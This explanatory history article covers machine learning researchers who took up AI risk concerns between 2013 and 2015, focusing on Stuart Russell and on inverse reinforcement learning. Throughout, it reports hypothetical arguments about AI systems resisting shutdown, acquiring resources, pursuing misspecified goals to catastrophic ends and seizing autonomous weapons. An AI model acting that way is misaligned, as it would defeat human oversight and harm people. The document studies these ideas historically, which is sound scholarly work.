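# Machine learning researchers who took up AI risk concerns, 2013 to 2015

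## Who were these researchers, and what is in dispute about them?

Between 2013 and 2015, a small number of machine learning researchers, along with students in neighbouring fields, began to say or act on the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity. The best known was Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Most of the others were graduate students. A loose group of philosophers, bloggers and independent researchers had already been arguing for this view for about a decade, mostly outside computer science departments, and critics accused them of ignoring machine learning. It is open to dispute whether the newcomers are evidence that this older group was in real contact with the field, or whether they reached the concern independently and the older group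 took credit afterwards.

### The AI risk community in 2013

In this dispute, "the AI risk community" means the people and groups who argued before 2013 that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Its oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Their stated purpose was to build a safe, self-improving AI, which Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. The institute only later turned to reducing the risk from AI built by others, and it took its present name in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The discussion site LessWrong grew out of posts Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in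 2006.

Until about 2012 these groups were most closely tied to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Their links with effective altruism grew stronger in 2013. Effective altruists try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, and those of them who worried about AI also belong to the community.

The field was small. In a 2015 review of it, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) put the Future of Humanity Institute's 2013 budget at about $1 million and MIRI's 2014 revenue at $1,237,557.

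The definition leaves out two borderline cases, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston, because they were too new to have argued for anything before 2013. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, co-founded both, and Russell was on CSER's advisory board by February 2014. Including the two organizations would show a good deal more contact with machine learning.

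The community's argument began with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, so its abilities might increase very fast. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes how Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others built on this idea in the 2000s. Bostrom held that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a very capable machine need not have goals that people would approve of. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, added that nearly every goal gives a machine reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since it cannot reach the goal otherwise. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which gives it reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and stop anyone who interferes. The harm in this example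 comes from the goal itself, not from the machine misunderstanding its instructions.

The argument does not depend on how anyone builds the machine, and Bostrom defined superintelligence to leave that question open. Much of the later dispute concerns this choice, which supporters could defend as making the argument general and critics could call a lack of interest in real systems.

### Machine learning and the events of 2012

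Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns a skill from data. To make software that recognises cats, a programmer supplies many labelled photographs instead of writing rules about ears and whiskers, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. Statistical methods of this kind had spread through AI well before 2013, and so had the idea of an AI system as an agent that perceives its surroundings and chooses the action with the best expected result.

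The community's writers shared that second idea, modelling an AI as an agent that maximises expected value. Burden notes that they were following a trend in AI research at large. They took decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, from academic AI, but made much less use of its work on how programs learn.

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is made of simple units that combine the numbers they receive and pass on the result, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between units. The idea was decades old and had a poor reputation. David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning in Montreal, recalls in his memoir *Diary of a Doomer* that a neuroscience lecturer introduced him to deep learning in 2009 and ended with the conventional wisdom that it did not work. In 2012 a team under Geoffrey Hinton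 at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, the leading image recognition contest, with a deep network called AlexNet, by a margin that Krueger calls unprecedented. Faster hardware had made it possible to train much larger networks than before.

Krueger gives three reasons why the method succeeded where others had failed, all concerning how a program represents what it sees. A network has units for single attributes and can combine them freely, so it does not need a separate unit for every combination. Its later layers build on its earlier ones, forming representations of whole objects from those of edges and textures. And it learns these representations from data, which matters because nobody knows how to write good ones by hand. Krueger had thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but after Hinton's online lectures he thought it was more like a couple of decades.

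Few people drew that conclusion so early. Krueger remembers deep learning at the end of 2012 as a fringe topic with a handful of research groups. Much of academic AI also paid little attention to deep learning in 2013, so it is less fair to accuse the community of neglecting deep learning than of neglecting statistical machine learning as a whole.

### The people

The table lists the main figures' posts and fields in or near 2013. The entries for Steinhardt and Amodei come from MIRI's notes of a meeting on 27 October 2013, and Krueger's comes from his memoir. The rest come from the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), prepared for a conference in January 2015. The students in this last group had probably begun their doctorates by 2013, but the biographies don't give starting dates.

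| Person | Post | Field | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor, UC Berkeley, with two research chairs in Paris from 2012 to 2014 | AI, including machine learning, probabilistic inference and planning | Future of Life Institute, January 2015 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Graduate student, Stanford | Computer science | MIRI, October 2013 |
| Dario Amodei | Postdoctoral researcher, Stanford | Biophysics | MIRI, October 2013 |
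| David Krueger | Master's student, University of Montreal, from 2013 | Deep learning | *Diary of a Doomer* |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student, UC Berkeley | Theoretical computer science | Future of Life Institute, January 2015 |
| Owain Evans | Doctoral student, MIT | Linguistics and philosophy | Future of Life Institute, January 2015 |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Doctoral student, Harvard | Statistics | Future of Life Institute, January 2015 |
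| Nick Hay | Doctoral student of Russell's, UC Berkeley | Metareasoning: how a program decides what to compute next | Future of Life Institute, January 2015 |

The usual label for this group, "machine learning researchers", fits only some of them. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a biophysicist in October 2013. By the time of Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, he was a research scientist at the Silicon Valley AI laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Christiano's prizes were for work on algorithms and learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn and how much data and computation they need, which is some distance from building systems that learn. Krakovna worked on Bayesian models, which are close to machine learning, but in a statistics department. Evans is harder to classify because he was a student in a philosophy department who, by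 January 2015, was working with a group at MIT on tools for probabilistic programming. When he signed an open letter that month, he gave his field as probabilistic computing.

By these descriptions, only Krueger worked in deep learning, and he had just started. Russell was the only senior figure, and his career had covered most of AI. The table therefore includes very few people who could help us judge whether the community had reached established machine learning researchers by 2013.

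The group includes both converts, who were already working in machine learning when they came to worry about AI risk, and entrants, who were already worried when they went into the field. Krueger is an entrant by his own account. He told Canada's parliament that he was already concerned about extinction when he went to Montreal, and wanted to find out what the experts thought. The distinction matters because a convert can show that the argument for AI risk persuaded someone who knew the field, whereas an entrant shows that it could lead someone into the field, which is little evidence of how well the people who first made the argument understood machine learning.

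### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Most of these people attended a closed conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with money and organisational help from Tallinn and CSER. The group photograph in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows Russell, Steinhardt, Christiano, Evans and Krakovna with Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Soon afterwards FLI published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it. Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, pledged $10 million for research. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants on 1 July to share about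 $7 million, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. The recipients included MIRI and a Berkeley project on learning human preferences from behaviour.

### The accusation and the two readings

Open Philanthropy found in a 2015 review that work on the risks of advanced AI was getting very little attention from dedicated researchers, and that very little of that attention came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. It also said that MIRI's research tended to involve more mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than much work in machine learning. A harsher criticism, common in later online arguments, is that MIRI bet against neural networks and lost. MIRI's defenders answer that it was looking for kinds of AI that would be easier to make safe. If they are right, MIRI made a judgement about machine learning, perhaps a bad one, rather than overlooking it.

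The researchers in the table are possible counter-evidence in this dispute. On what may be called the engagement reading, they show that the AI risk community was in real contact with machine learning. On the outsider reading, they came to the concern on their own and the community claimed the credit later. Both readings are reconstructions, as there seems to be no published debate between defenders of the two. The people involved mostly wrote about particular meetings, papers and colleagues.

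There is good evidence of contact between these researchers and the AI risk community. Steinhardt and Amodei had a conversation with Yudkowsky in 2013, and the edited transcript runs to 62 pages. Both were scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy, whose staff had been talking to MIRI since 2011. In early 2014 Open Philanthropy also interviewed Russell, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, all senior computer scientists. It was looking into the subject then to learn why the arguments had drawn so little engagement from mainstream computer scientists, so the interviews are also a sign that people close to the community thought contact was missing.

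The main support for the outsider reading is that a computer scientist did not need MIRI to become worried about AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. The AI profession's association convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009, which the 2015 letter cited as a precedent. In a 2013 blog post quoted by Timelines Wiki, MIRI itself described the legal scholar Richard Posner's 2004 discussion of AI risk as apparently independent of the tradition of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Agreement with the community is therefore poor evidence that a researcher learned from it, though these examples don't prove that any given researcher in the table came to the concern independently.

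### Four tests

The same researcher can look like a recruit or an outsider depending on which facts one picks. It therefore helps to ask the same four questions about each: how they first encountered the argument, whether they took part in the community, whether the community changed its work in response, and whether it claimed them as one of its own at the time or only later.

Evidence of how a researcher first encountered the argument is often weak, because most of it is memory, sometimes recorded ten years later. A researcher could also have several influences. Krueger had heard about the importance of AI from a fellow student who admired the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had his own worries about economic competition, and knew that people in "obscure corners of the internet" were making similar arguments, which he thought were pretty good. The engagement reading requires that the community's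 writings or members influenced the person's view, not just that the person had heard of them.

Taking part is easier to document, because meetings, fellowships, posts and grants leave dated records. But people took part to different degrees, and doing so did not mean they agreed. Steinhardt and Amodei, for example, disputed much of what Yudkowsky told them. Signing the 2015 letter is even weaker evidence of agreement, because the letter recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and does not mention extinction. Open Philanthropy was unsure how far the signatories meant to endorse the idea that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. The order of events also matters, because joining a board in 2014 cannot explain why a researcher became worried in 2012.

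One-way contact is closer to outreach than to engagement, so how the community responded is also relevant. If machine learning researchers told MIRI that its approach was unlikely to work, for example, it matters whether MIRI then changed whom it hired or which problems it worked on. Timing alone cannot show that a change was a response to these researchers. Burden describes research on the subject as largely theoretical before 2014 and increasingly empirical afterwards. The newcomers may have prompted that shift, but Burden attributes it to the success of deep learning and the attention drawn by Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Either could have had the same effect even if nobody in the table had ever spoken to MIRI.

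Several of these researchers later became famous, and any movement has a motive to remember famous people as its own, so documents from the period are better evidence for claims of credit than later histories. In notes from October 2013, MIRI called Steinhardt and Amodei members of the effective altruism community, before either was well known, but did not place them in its own circle. After the Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Humanity Institute welcomed the attention to research it had been "pushing for so hard" and noted that Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, had drafted the letter with Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark of FLI. It was taking some credit for the cause, but did not describe Russell as one of its own. CSER's notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) referred to "AI scientists and AI safety researchers", naming Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the latter and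 introducing Russell simply as a Berkeley AI professor.

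## How did Stuart Russell come to worry about advanced AI?

Several years before MIRI existed, Russell was already asking what would happen if AI research succeeded. But by his own account, he became convinced only in 2013 that this might be the most important question facing humanity. By then he and Peter Norvig had already cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro in their textbook. Parts of his history therefore support each of the two readings. Many documents from the time survive, and they don't always match the story he and his interviewers later told.

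### An open question, 1980s to 2010

In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book about keeping control of AI, Russell recounts that a novel led him to ask what would happen if AI research succeeded. He had just moved to Berkeley when he read David Lodge's *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of famous critics what follows if everyone agrees with them, and the critics are at a loss. Russell thought someone could ask the leaders of AI a similar question, because they wanted to build machines at least as intelligent as people but had hardly considered what would happen if they did. He and Norvig ended the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", in which they raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

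Russell also raised the question with his colleagues at "The Big Picture", a workshop he ran in the late 1990s. He came away thinking that few of them wanted to discuss where major advances might lead in the long run. He described the workshop in an interview summarised in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew.

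The third edition of the textbook, which came out in 2009 (Russell dates it to 2010), contains a much darker discussion. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reproduces long passages from it. Russell and Norvig list six risks of developing AI. They give a paragraph or two each to lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, the loss of people's sense of being unique, deliberate misuse and the loss of accountability. They spend three and a half pages on the sixth, that success might mean the end of the human race.

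Russell and Norvig describe three ways in which an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software. First, it could misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system, for example, might detect an attack that is not happening and launch a counterattack. Second, it could have the wrong utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes and choose the best one. If the rule is to minimise human suffering, the highest-scoring action is to kill everyone quickly, because people will always find some way to suffer. Third, its learning could turn it into something its designers did not intend. They call this last danger the most serious and introduce I. J. Good's intelligence explosion to explain it.

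Russell and Norvig cite the AI risk community in the same pages. They cite a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky for the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but recognise that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. They also cite a 2008 paper by Omohundro for the hypothesis that even a chess program could endanger society. They conclude from this and a similar example of Marvin Minsky's that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards even if it is only meant to play chess or prove theorems.

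Russell had therefore encountered the community's arguments more than three years before he spoke publicly about the risk. How much they affected him is unclear. The book has two authors, and either could have written the passage. The passage also surveys opinion near the end of a textbook without endorsing it, and the same pages mention the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. But Russell co-wrote a book that summarizes Yudkowsky's position, so it is implausible that he later reached his view without knowing that the community existed.

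### Going public, 2013 and 2014

In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By 2013 he was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream. He told GiveWell at the time that the case for putting off the subject was weaker than it had been five to ten years earlier, because progress had sped up in many areas of AI and companies could gain billions of dollars from marginal improvements to algorithms. In the book, he dates the dramatic advances in speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation from about 2011, which is consistent with this account.

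Russell's first documented public step was to organise and chair a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the field's main international meeting, in Beijing in August 2013. A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute gives the date as 9 August and the title as "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?", nearly the heading he had used in 1995. The panellists included Henry Kautz, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, and Sebastian Thrun, who developed Google's driverless car. The fourth panellist, Anders Sandberg, was a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute and a member of the AI risk community. This was the first time Russell raised the subject before a large audience of his peers.

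Bryson (2013) wrote down her memories of the panel later that month in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. She would have called the topic AI ethics, but Russell resisted that description. About half of the 90 minutes went to discussion, which was intense but cordial, and the panel argued over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. Bryson recalled that when an audience member asked for recommendations, Russell wanted AI researchers to think hard and organise themselves as scientists working on biological weapons had done, and to do better than the physicists. Thrun was extremely optimistic and perhaps wanted people not to be afraid. The speakers had wondered whether anyone would come, because the panel was on a Friday afternoon after the last contributed talks, but the hall was full. Russell's impression from the 1990s that his colleagues were not interested was therefore out of date, at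 least as far as curiosity went, though the attendance doesn't show how many people agreed with him.

In November 2013 Russell spoke to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies in a catastrophe, everyone lives forever, people invent faster-than-light travel, superior aliens arrive, or people build superintelligent AI. He chose superintelligent AI because it could help people avoid physical catastrophes and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. He then asked the audience to imagine that an alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. People would panic, he said, yet they were barely responding to the prospect of superintelligent AI. He added that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps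 the last.

The same line about the biggest event in history appeared in print on 19 April 2014, in a *Huffington Post* article that Russell wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article reviewed *Transcendence*, a film in which activists worried about superintelligent AI shoot a Berkeley AI professor. From then on, Russell writes, he was publicly committed to the view that his own field "posed a potential risk to my own species". He had joined CSER's advisory board by the end of February, and Tegmark was a co-founder of FLI, so by the spring Russell was working with both of the newer organisations.

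### The conversation of 28 February 2014

GiveWell's interview with Russell is the fullest record of his thinking in this period. The interviewers were Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst at GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford student who had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's approach four months earlier. GiveWell's staff summarized Russell's main points in the interview notes, so the wording may not be his.

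Russell expected powerful AI to have large effects that were probably good on balance, but he saw a very wide range of possible outcomes. Hardly anyone was studying the risks in an organised way. The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009 had mainly concluded that such technology was too far off to be a present concern. The US Air Force had begun a programme on testing and verifying autonomous systems, but he expected it to concentrate on the next generation of aircraft and weapons. A society devoted to artificial general intelligence sometimes discussed risk "in broad brushstrokes". He spoke more warmly of CSER, which was trying to turn abstract theorising about risk into technical inquiry, though its work was at an early stage. His survey did not mention MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

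Russell gave several reasons why AI researchers paid little attention to long-term risk. Most were busy with problems that mattered in the near future. The international community was large and fragmented, with no single body to set guidelines. Many researchers were deeply invested in the benefits of AI and took warnings as an attack on the field by people afraid of technology. Russell thought these researchers had misjudged the trade-off. In his view, society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it appeared safe, and reckless use would forfeit the benefits.

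The remaining reason the field did not take the subject seriously was its reputation. According to the notes, harm from highly advanced machines had for years been the concern of science fiction and of "a fringe part of the AI community (usually lacking strong technical credentials)". Russell named nobody, and he was judging these people's qualifications, not whether their arguments were right. Five years later he called the same kind of people outsiders. It is reasonable to think he had MIRI at least partly in mind in the notes, since it was the oldest organisation making the case and few of its staff had conventional careers in AI, but they don't establish this.

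Russell nevertheless used the community's best-known argument, Bostrom's paperclip argument. He began with the difficulty of writing a utility function that would never lead a machine to an unacceptable decision. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, so nobody needs to write the function down. But Russell pointed out that somebody still has to define when the machine receives the reward. That definition also specifies what the machine should achieve, so it can be wrong in the same way. He concluded that the paperclip argument applies to both approaches.

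Bostrom had stated his argument for any kind of machine, and Russell showed how it applies to a system that learns. This is a short step, but it bears on the accusation that the community ignored machine learning. According to the notes, the only ready model for preparing an intelligent system to behave sensibly among people was child-rearing, which is far from perfect and might not carry over to machines. The notes do not mention Russell's own earlier research on inferring a reward from observed behaviour.

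Some of Russell's other ideas were closer to MIRI's style of work than his remark about credentials suggests. He distinguished intelligent agents, which make decisions, from theorem-provers, which only judge whether a proposition is valid. A superintelligent theorem-prover would still be dangerous, but mostly to the extent that people acted on its results, so the central question would be who could own or use one. In theory, a powerful enough theorem-prover could also check whether the design of a superintelligent agent was safe. This would require a formal statement of the agent's desired properties, and experts disagreed about whether anyone could write one. Open Philanthropy later remarked on how much formal logic MIRI's research contained, but Russell was thinking about formal proof too.

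Russell thought the main obstacle to research was the lack of a technical framework, meaning an agreed way of stating the problems so that researchers could work on them rigorously. He suggested that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for one or two weeks to build one. They would then probably need a few years to publish the framework and get some useful results. After that, government science funders such as the National Science Foundation or the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, might pay for a full programme. He thought government funding before then was possible but unlikely.

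The Puerto Rico conference took place ten months later, and FLI chose its grant recipients within another six months, before anyone had settled on the kind of framework Russell described.

At the end of the interview he recommended talking to Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, Bart Selman of Cornell, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, and Bostrom. The first three were established AI researchers. He didn't recommend anyone from MIRI, but this may mean little, since GiveWell's staff already knew MIRI.

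### What he credited to Omohundro and Bostrom

Russell acknowledged his intellectual debts most clearly in a November 2014 debate on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss one another's essays. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) had argued that fear of AI repeats old religious ideas in technical terms. He asked readers to imagine cheap drones that fly around killing people. He argued that it makes little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm directs them, because the harm comes from the drone, and that worrying about the algorithm distracts people from the political problem of controlling dangerous devices. The site's editor invited replies and mentioned Bostrom's newly published *Superintelligence* as part of the background.

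In his reply, which the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted in part, Russell argued that the danger lay in "the ability to make high-quality decisions", and did not depend on machines becoming conscious. Quality here means how well the expected outcome scores on a utility function that people have supplied. That function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. Any sufficiently capable system will also prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. Omohundro had made this second point in 2008.

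Russell then gave a mathematical reason why a mismatch could be so harmful. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often set the other variables to extreme values. For example, a delivery robot whose only objective is to minimise travel time would drive closer to pedestrians to save a fraction of a second, because its objective doesn't include their safety. It would keep giving up safety for speed until it reached some physical limit. Changing the robot's colour wouldn't make it faster, so that variable need not become extreme. If one of the neglected variables is something people care about, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

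The paperclip machine is an extreme case of the same problem, with the number of paperclips as the only variable that counts. Russell's version has the advantage of not requiring superhuman intelligence. He wrote that researchers would have to solve what he called the value alignment problem even for relatively unintelligent systems that work around people. He wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and to treat alignment as an ordinary part of AI research, as containment is in nuclear fusion research. He did not want governments to regulate basic research.

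According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), Russell conceded that critics had refuted many unconvincing arguments for AI risk, but held that the more substantial ones "proposed by Omohundro, Bostrom and others" remained largely unchallenged. This is strong evidence that he owed an intellectual debt to them, because he volunteered the credit in public when a professor who wanted to protect his standing in the field had some reason not to. He did not name Yudkowsky, whom he and Norvig had cited alongside Omohundro in 2009, though "others" may include him.

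### Where the later stories differ from the record

Russell became much better known after 2015, and interviewers began to ask when he had changed his mind. The most popular answer is a story set on the Paris Metro. In the version in *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article based partly on a 2022 interview, he was travelling to a choir rehearsal one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience. He reasoned that machines do not know what people value, so designers should build them to be permanently uncertain about human objectives and to keep learning what people want.

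The date is unreliable. In *Will AI rule the world?*, de Quetteville puts the same journey "nearly 10 years ago". His article appeared after *Human Compatible* and describes General Sir Nick Carter as head of Britain's armed forces, a post he left in 2021, so the journey would have taken place in about 2012 at the latest. Russell held his Paris posts from 2012 to 2014, so both dates are just possible.

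The story is about a solution, not how Russell came to worry. If the journey took place in 2014, he had already been convinced of the problem for some time. GiveWell's notes and the passages of the Edge comment that the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted both cover the problem, but neither includes his proposed solution, a permanently uncertain machine. This is consistent with de Quetteville's version, in which Russell says the idea came to him in a flash and he "tucked it away".

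Part of Russell's idea that a machine should be unsure what people want had already appeared in his 2009 textbook with Norvig. In the paragraph on Yudkowsky, they wrote that programmers cannot simply give a machine a fixed utility function, because people's values change. A powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time, they wrote, would now be fighting to bring back slavery. Their point about changing values is different from the idea that the machine should be uncertain, but both reject an objective that the designers write down once.

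TIME reports that Russell became a vocal advocate of a ban on autonomous weapons after Human Rights Watch emailed him in 2013. The email may not explain his wider concern about AI, because he has kept the two subjects apart. The GiveWell notes list autonomous weapons under present-day ethical issues, separately from superintelligent systems. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said the trouble with such weapons is that someone could deploy them by the billion, not that they would be clever enough to take over the world. His main concern was that people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a technology they had no idea how to control. The one link he saw between the two was that an AI system without a body could seize a fleet of autonomous weapons and use it.

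Russell chaired the Beijing panel, in front of a full hall, three months before the November 2013 Dulwich talk that he describes in *Human Compatible* as the first time he tried out his ideas in public. This is consistent with the book if he meant his first talk to a general audience, or the first time he set out his own ideas at length instead of chairing a discussion of other people's. But anyone who relies on the book alone will miss the panel, and won't learn that he took the subject to AI researchers before he took it to the public.

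Accounts of who drafted the January 2015 letter also differ. According to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), Russell drafted it and was the first to sign. The Future of Humanity Institute credited Tegmark and its own Daniel Dewey as well, so the first account leaves out a member of the AI risk community.

Most of these differences are minor, and some come from journalists, but one affects how we read Russell's history. Writers tend to describe his worry as either very old or sudden. Chace reports in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* that Russell had been thinking about human-level AI for over 20 years, whereas TIME says he became preoccupied with "What if we succeed?" in about 2013. The record supports the view that he had long considered the question but had only recently become convinced of the danger. De Quetteville adds that the danger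 was "no great shock" to Russell, who had read a lot of science fiction as a child.

### An independent route or a debt?

Several facts support the view that Russell reached the concern independently. He published the question in 1995, five years before the organisation that became MIRI was founded, and ran a workshop on it in the same decade. In 2014 he gave faster progress and commercial pressure as reasons for acting now, both of which he had observed in his own field. An expert on machines that maximise a utility function could also see for himself the central difficulty, that such a machine will do harm if the function is wrong. He and Norvig illustrated this in 2009 with the example of human suffering, which they did not credit to anyone in the passage MIRI reproduced. In its October 2013 post about the textbook and the Beijing panel, MIRI welcomed the academic exposure and mentioned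 no contact with Russell.

Supporters of the engagement reading can answer that Russell went about fifteen years without reaching a firm conclusion. The 1995 edition left the matter open, and the 2009 edition's pages on the end of the human race drew on Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. In 2014 he twice relied on the community's arguments by name. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cannot have prompted this, because it came out in the summer of 2014, after the Beijing panel, the GiveWell interview and the article with Hawking. If the community influenced him, it did so through earlier papers, published when few people in AI were paying attention to it.

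The two arguments mostly concern different things, so neither refutes the other. The question was Russell's own, and progress in AI best explains why he decided in 2013 that it was urgent. He seems to have taken from the community part of the reasoning that led from the question to his conclusion, above all Omohundro's point about self-preservation and resources. That point matters a great deal because, without it, a badly chosen objective looks like a fault that engineers could correct by switching the machine off.

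His contact with the community was also uneven. He shared a platform with Sandberg, recommended Bostrom to GiveWell and drafted a letter with Dewey, all of them from the Future of Humanity Institute. There is much less evidence of a link with MIRI before 2015, mainly a citation of Yudkowsky in a textbook Russell co-wrote. Later signs of contact include an undated set of Russell's slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, on MIRI's website. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) also lists the pages where *Human Compatible* refers to that blog, which is close to LessWrong. But later contact cannot explain a conviction he had formed by 2013. Critics mainly accused MIRI of ignoring machine learning, and Russell's history is a much better defence against that charge for the Oxford philosophers than for MIRI.

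## Did work on inverse reinforcement learning lead people to the concern?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Russell helped invent the method in the late 1990s, and his group later built much of its work on AI risk around it, but the dates suggest that it did not lead him to the concern. In 1995, three years before his first paper on the method, he first asked in print what would happen if AI succeeded. He became convinced of the danger only in 2013, fifteen years after that paper. Andrew Ng, who developed the method with him, knew the same mathematics and publicly dismissed the concern.

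### The method

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the program searches for behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that an agent was acting optimally in a decision problem with an unknown reward, and asked which rewards would make its behaviour optimal. They suggested two uses for the answer, neither related to preventing a catastrophe. A machine could learn a skill from an expert's example, or a scientist could find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

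The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) illustrates the first use with driving. To write a driving reward by hand, a programmer would have to list everything that matters on the road and decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. The inverse method estimates these weights from records of people driving. Ng and Russell thought this was worth doing because they considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

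Their mathematics concerns a Markov decision process, a problem in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Suppose the observed policy chooses the same action, a₁, in every state. (This loses nothing, because one can relabel the actions in each state.) Ng and Russell proved that the policy is optimal exactly when

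(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the list of rewards, one number for each state.
- Pₐ₁ is a table of probabilities for the observed action. The entry in row i and column j is the chance of moving from state i to state j when the agent takes a₁. Pₐ is the same table for another action, a.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much.
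- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse.
- "≥ 0" means that every number in the resulting list is zero or more.

On the right of the formula, (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward an agent collects by starting there and taking a₁ forever. Multiplying by Pₐ₁ − Pₐ gives the average value of the next state under a₁ minus its average value under a. The condition therefore holds when the agent could never gain by taking a different action for one step and then returning to its policy.

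### A two-state example

In a simple example, a person is in a house with two rooms, a sitting room (A) and a kitchen (B). At each step the person can choose "go to A" or "go to B", and either choice always succeeds. Choosing the room they are already in means staying there. An observer sees the person choose "go to B" every time, so a₁ is "go to B".

Every row of Pₐ₁ is (0, 1), because the next state is always B, and every row of Pₐ is (1, 0). The difference between them is (−1, 1) in both rows, so the condition requires the value of B to be at least the value of A. Those values are:

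V(A) = R(A) + γR(B) + γ²R(B) + … = R(A) + γR(B)/(1 − γ)

V(B) = R(B) + γR(B) + γ²R(B) + … = R(B)/(1 − γ)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves R(B) − R(A), since the discount factor cancels, so the condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). For example, with γ = 0.9, R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1, the values are 9 and 10, which differ by 1.

Infinitely many rewards satisfy this. The sitting room could be worth 0 and the kitchen 1, or 0 and 1,000, or −10 and −9. Zero everywhere also fits, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all their algorithms.

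Watching for longer would not help, because the person would keep going to the kitchen. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data a program needs when it must also learn how the environment behaves. With *n* states and *k* actions, the number of samples grows roughly as *n*² log(*nk*), provided some reward makes the observed policy strictly better than the alternatives. But that much data guarantees only a reward that explains the behaviour, which may not be the person's actual reward.

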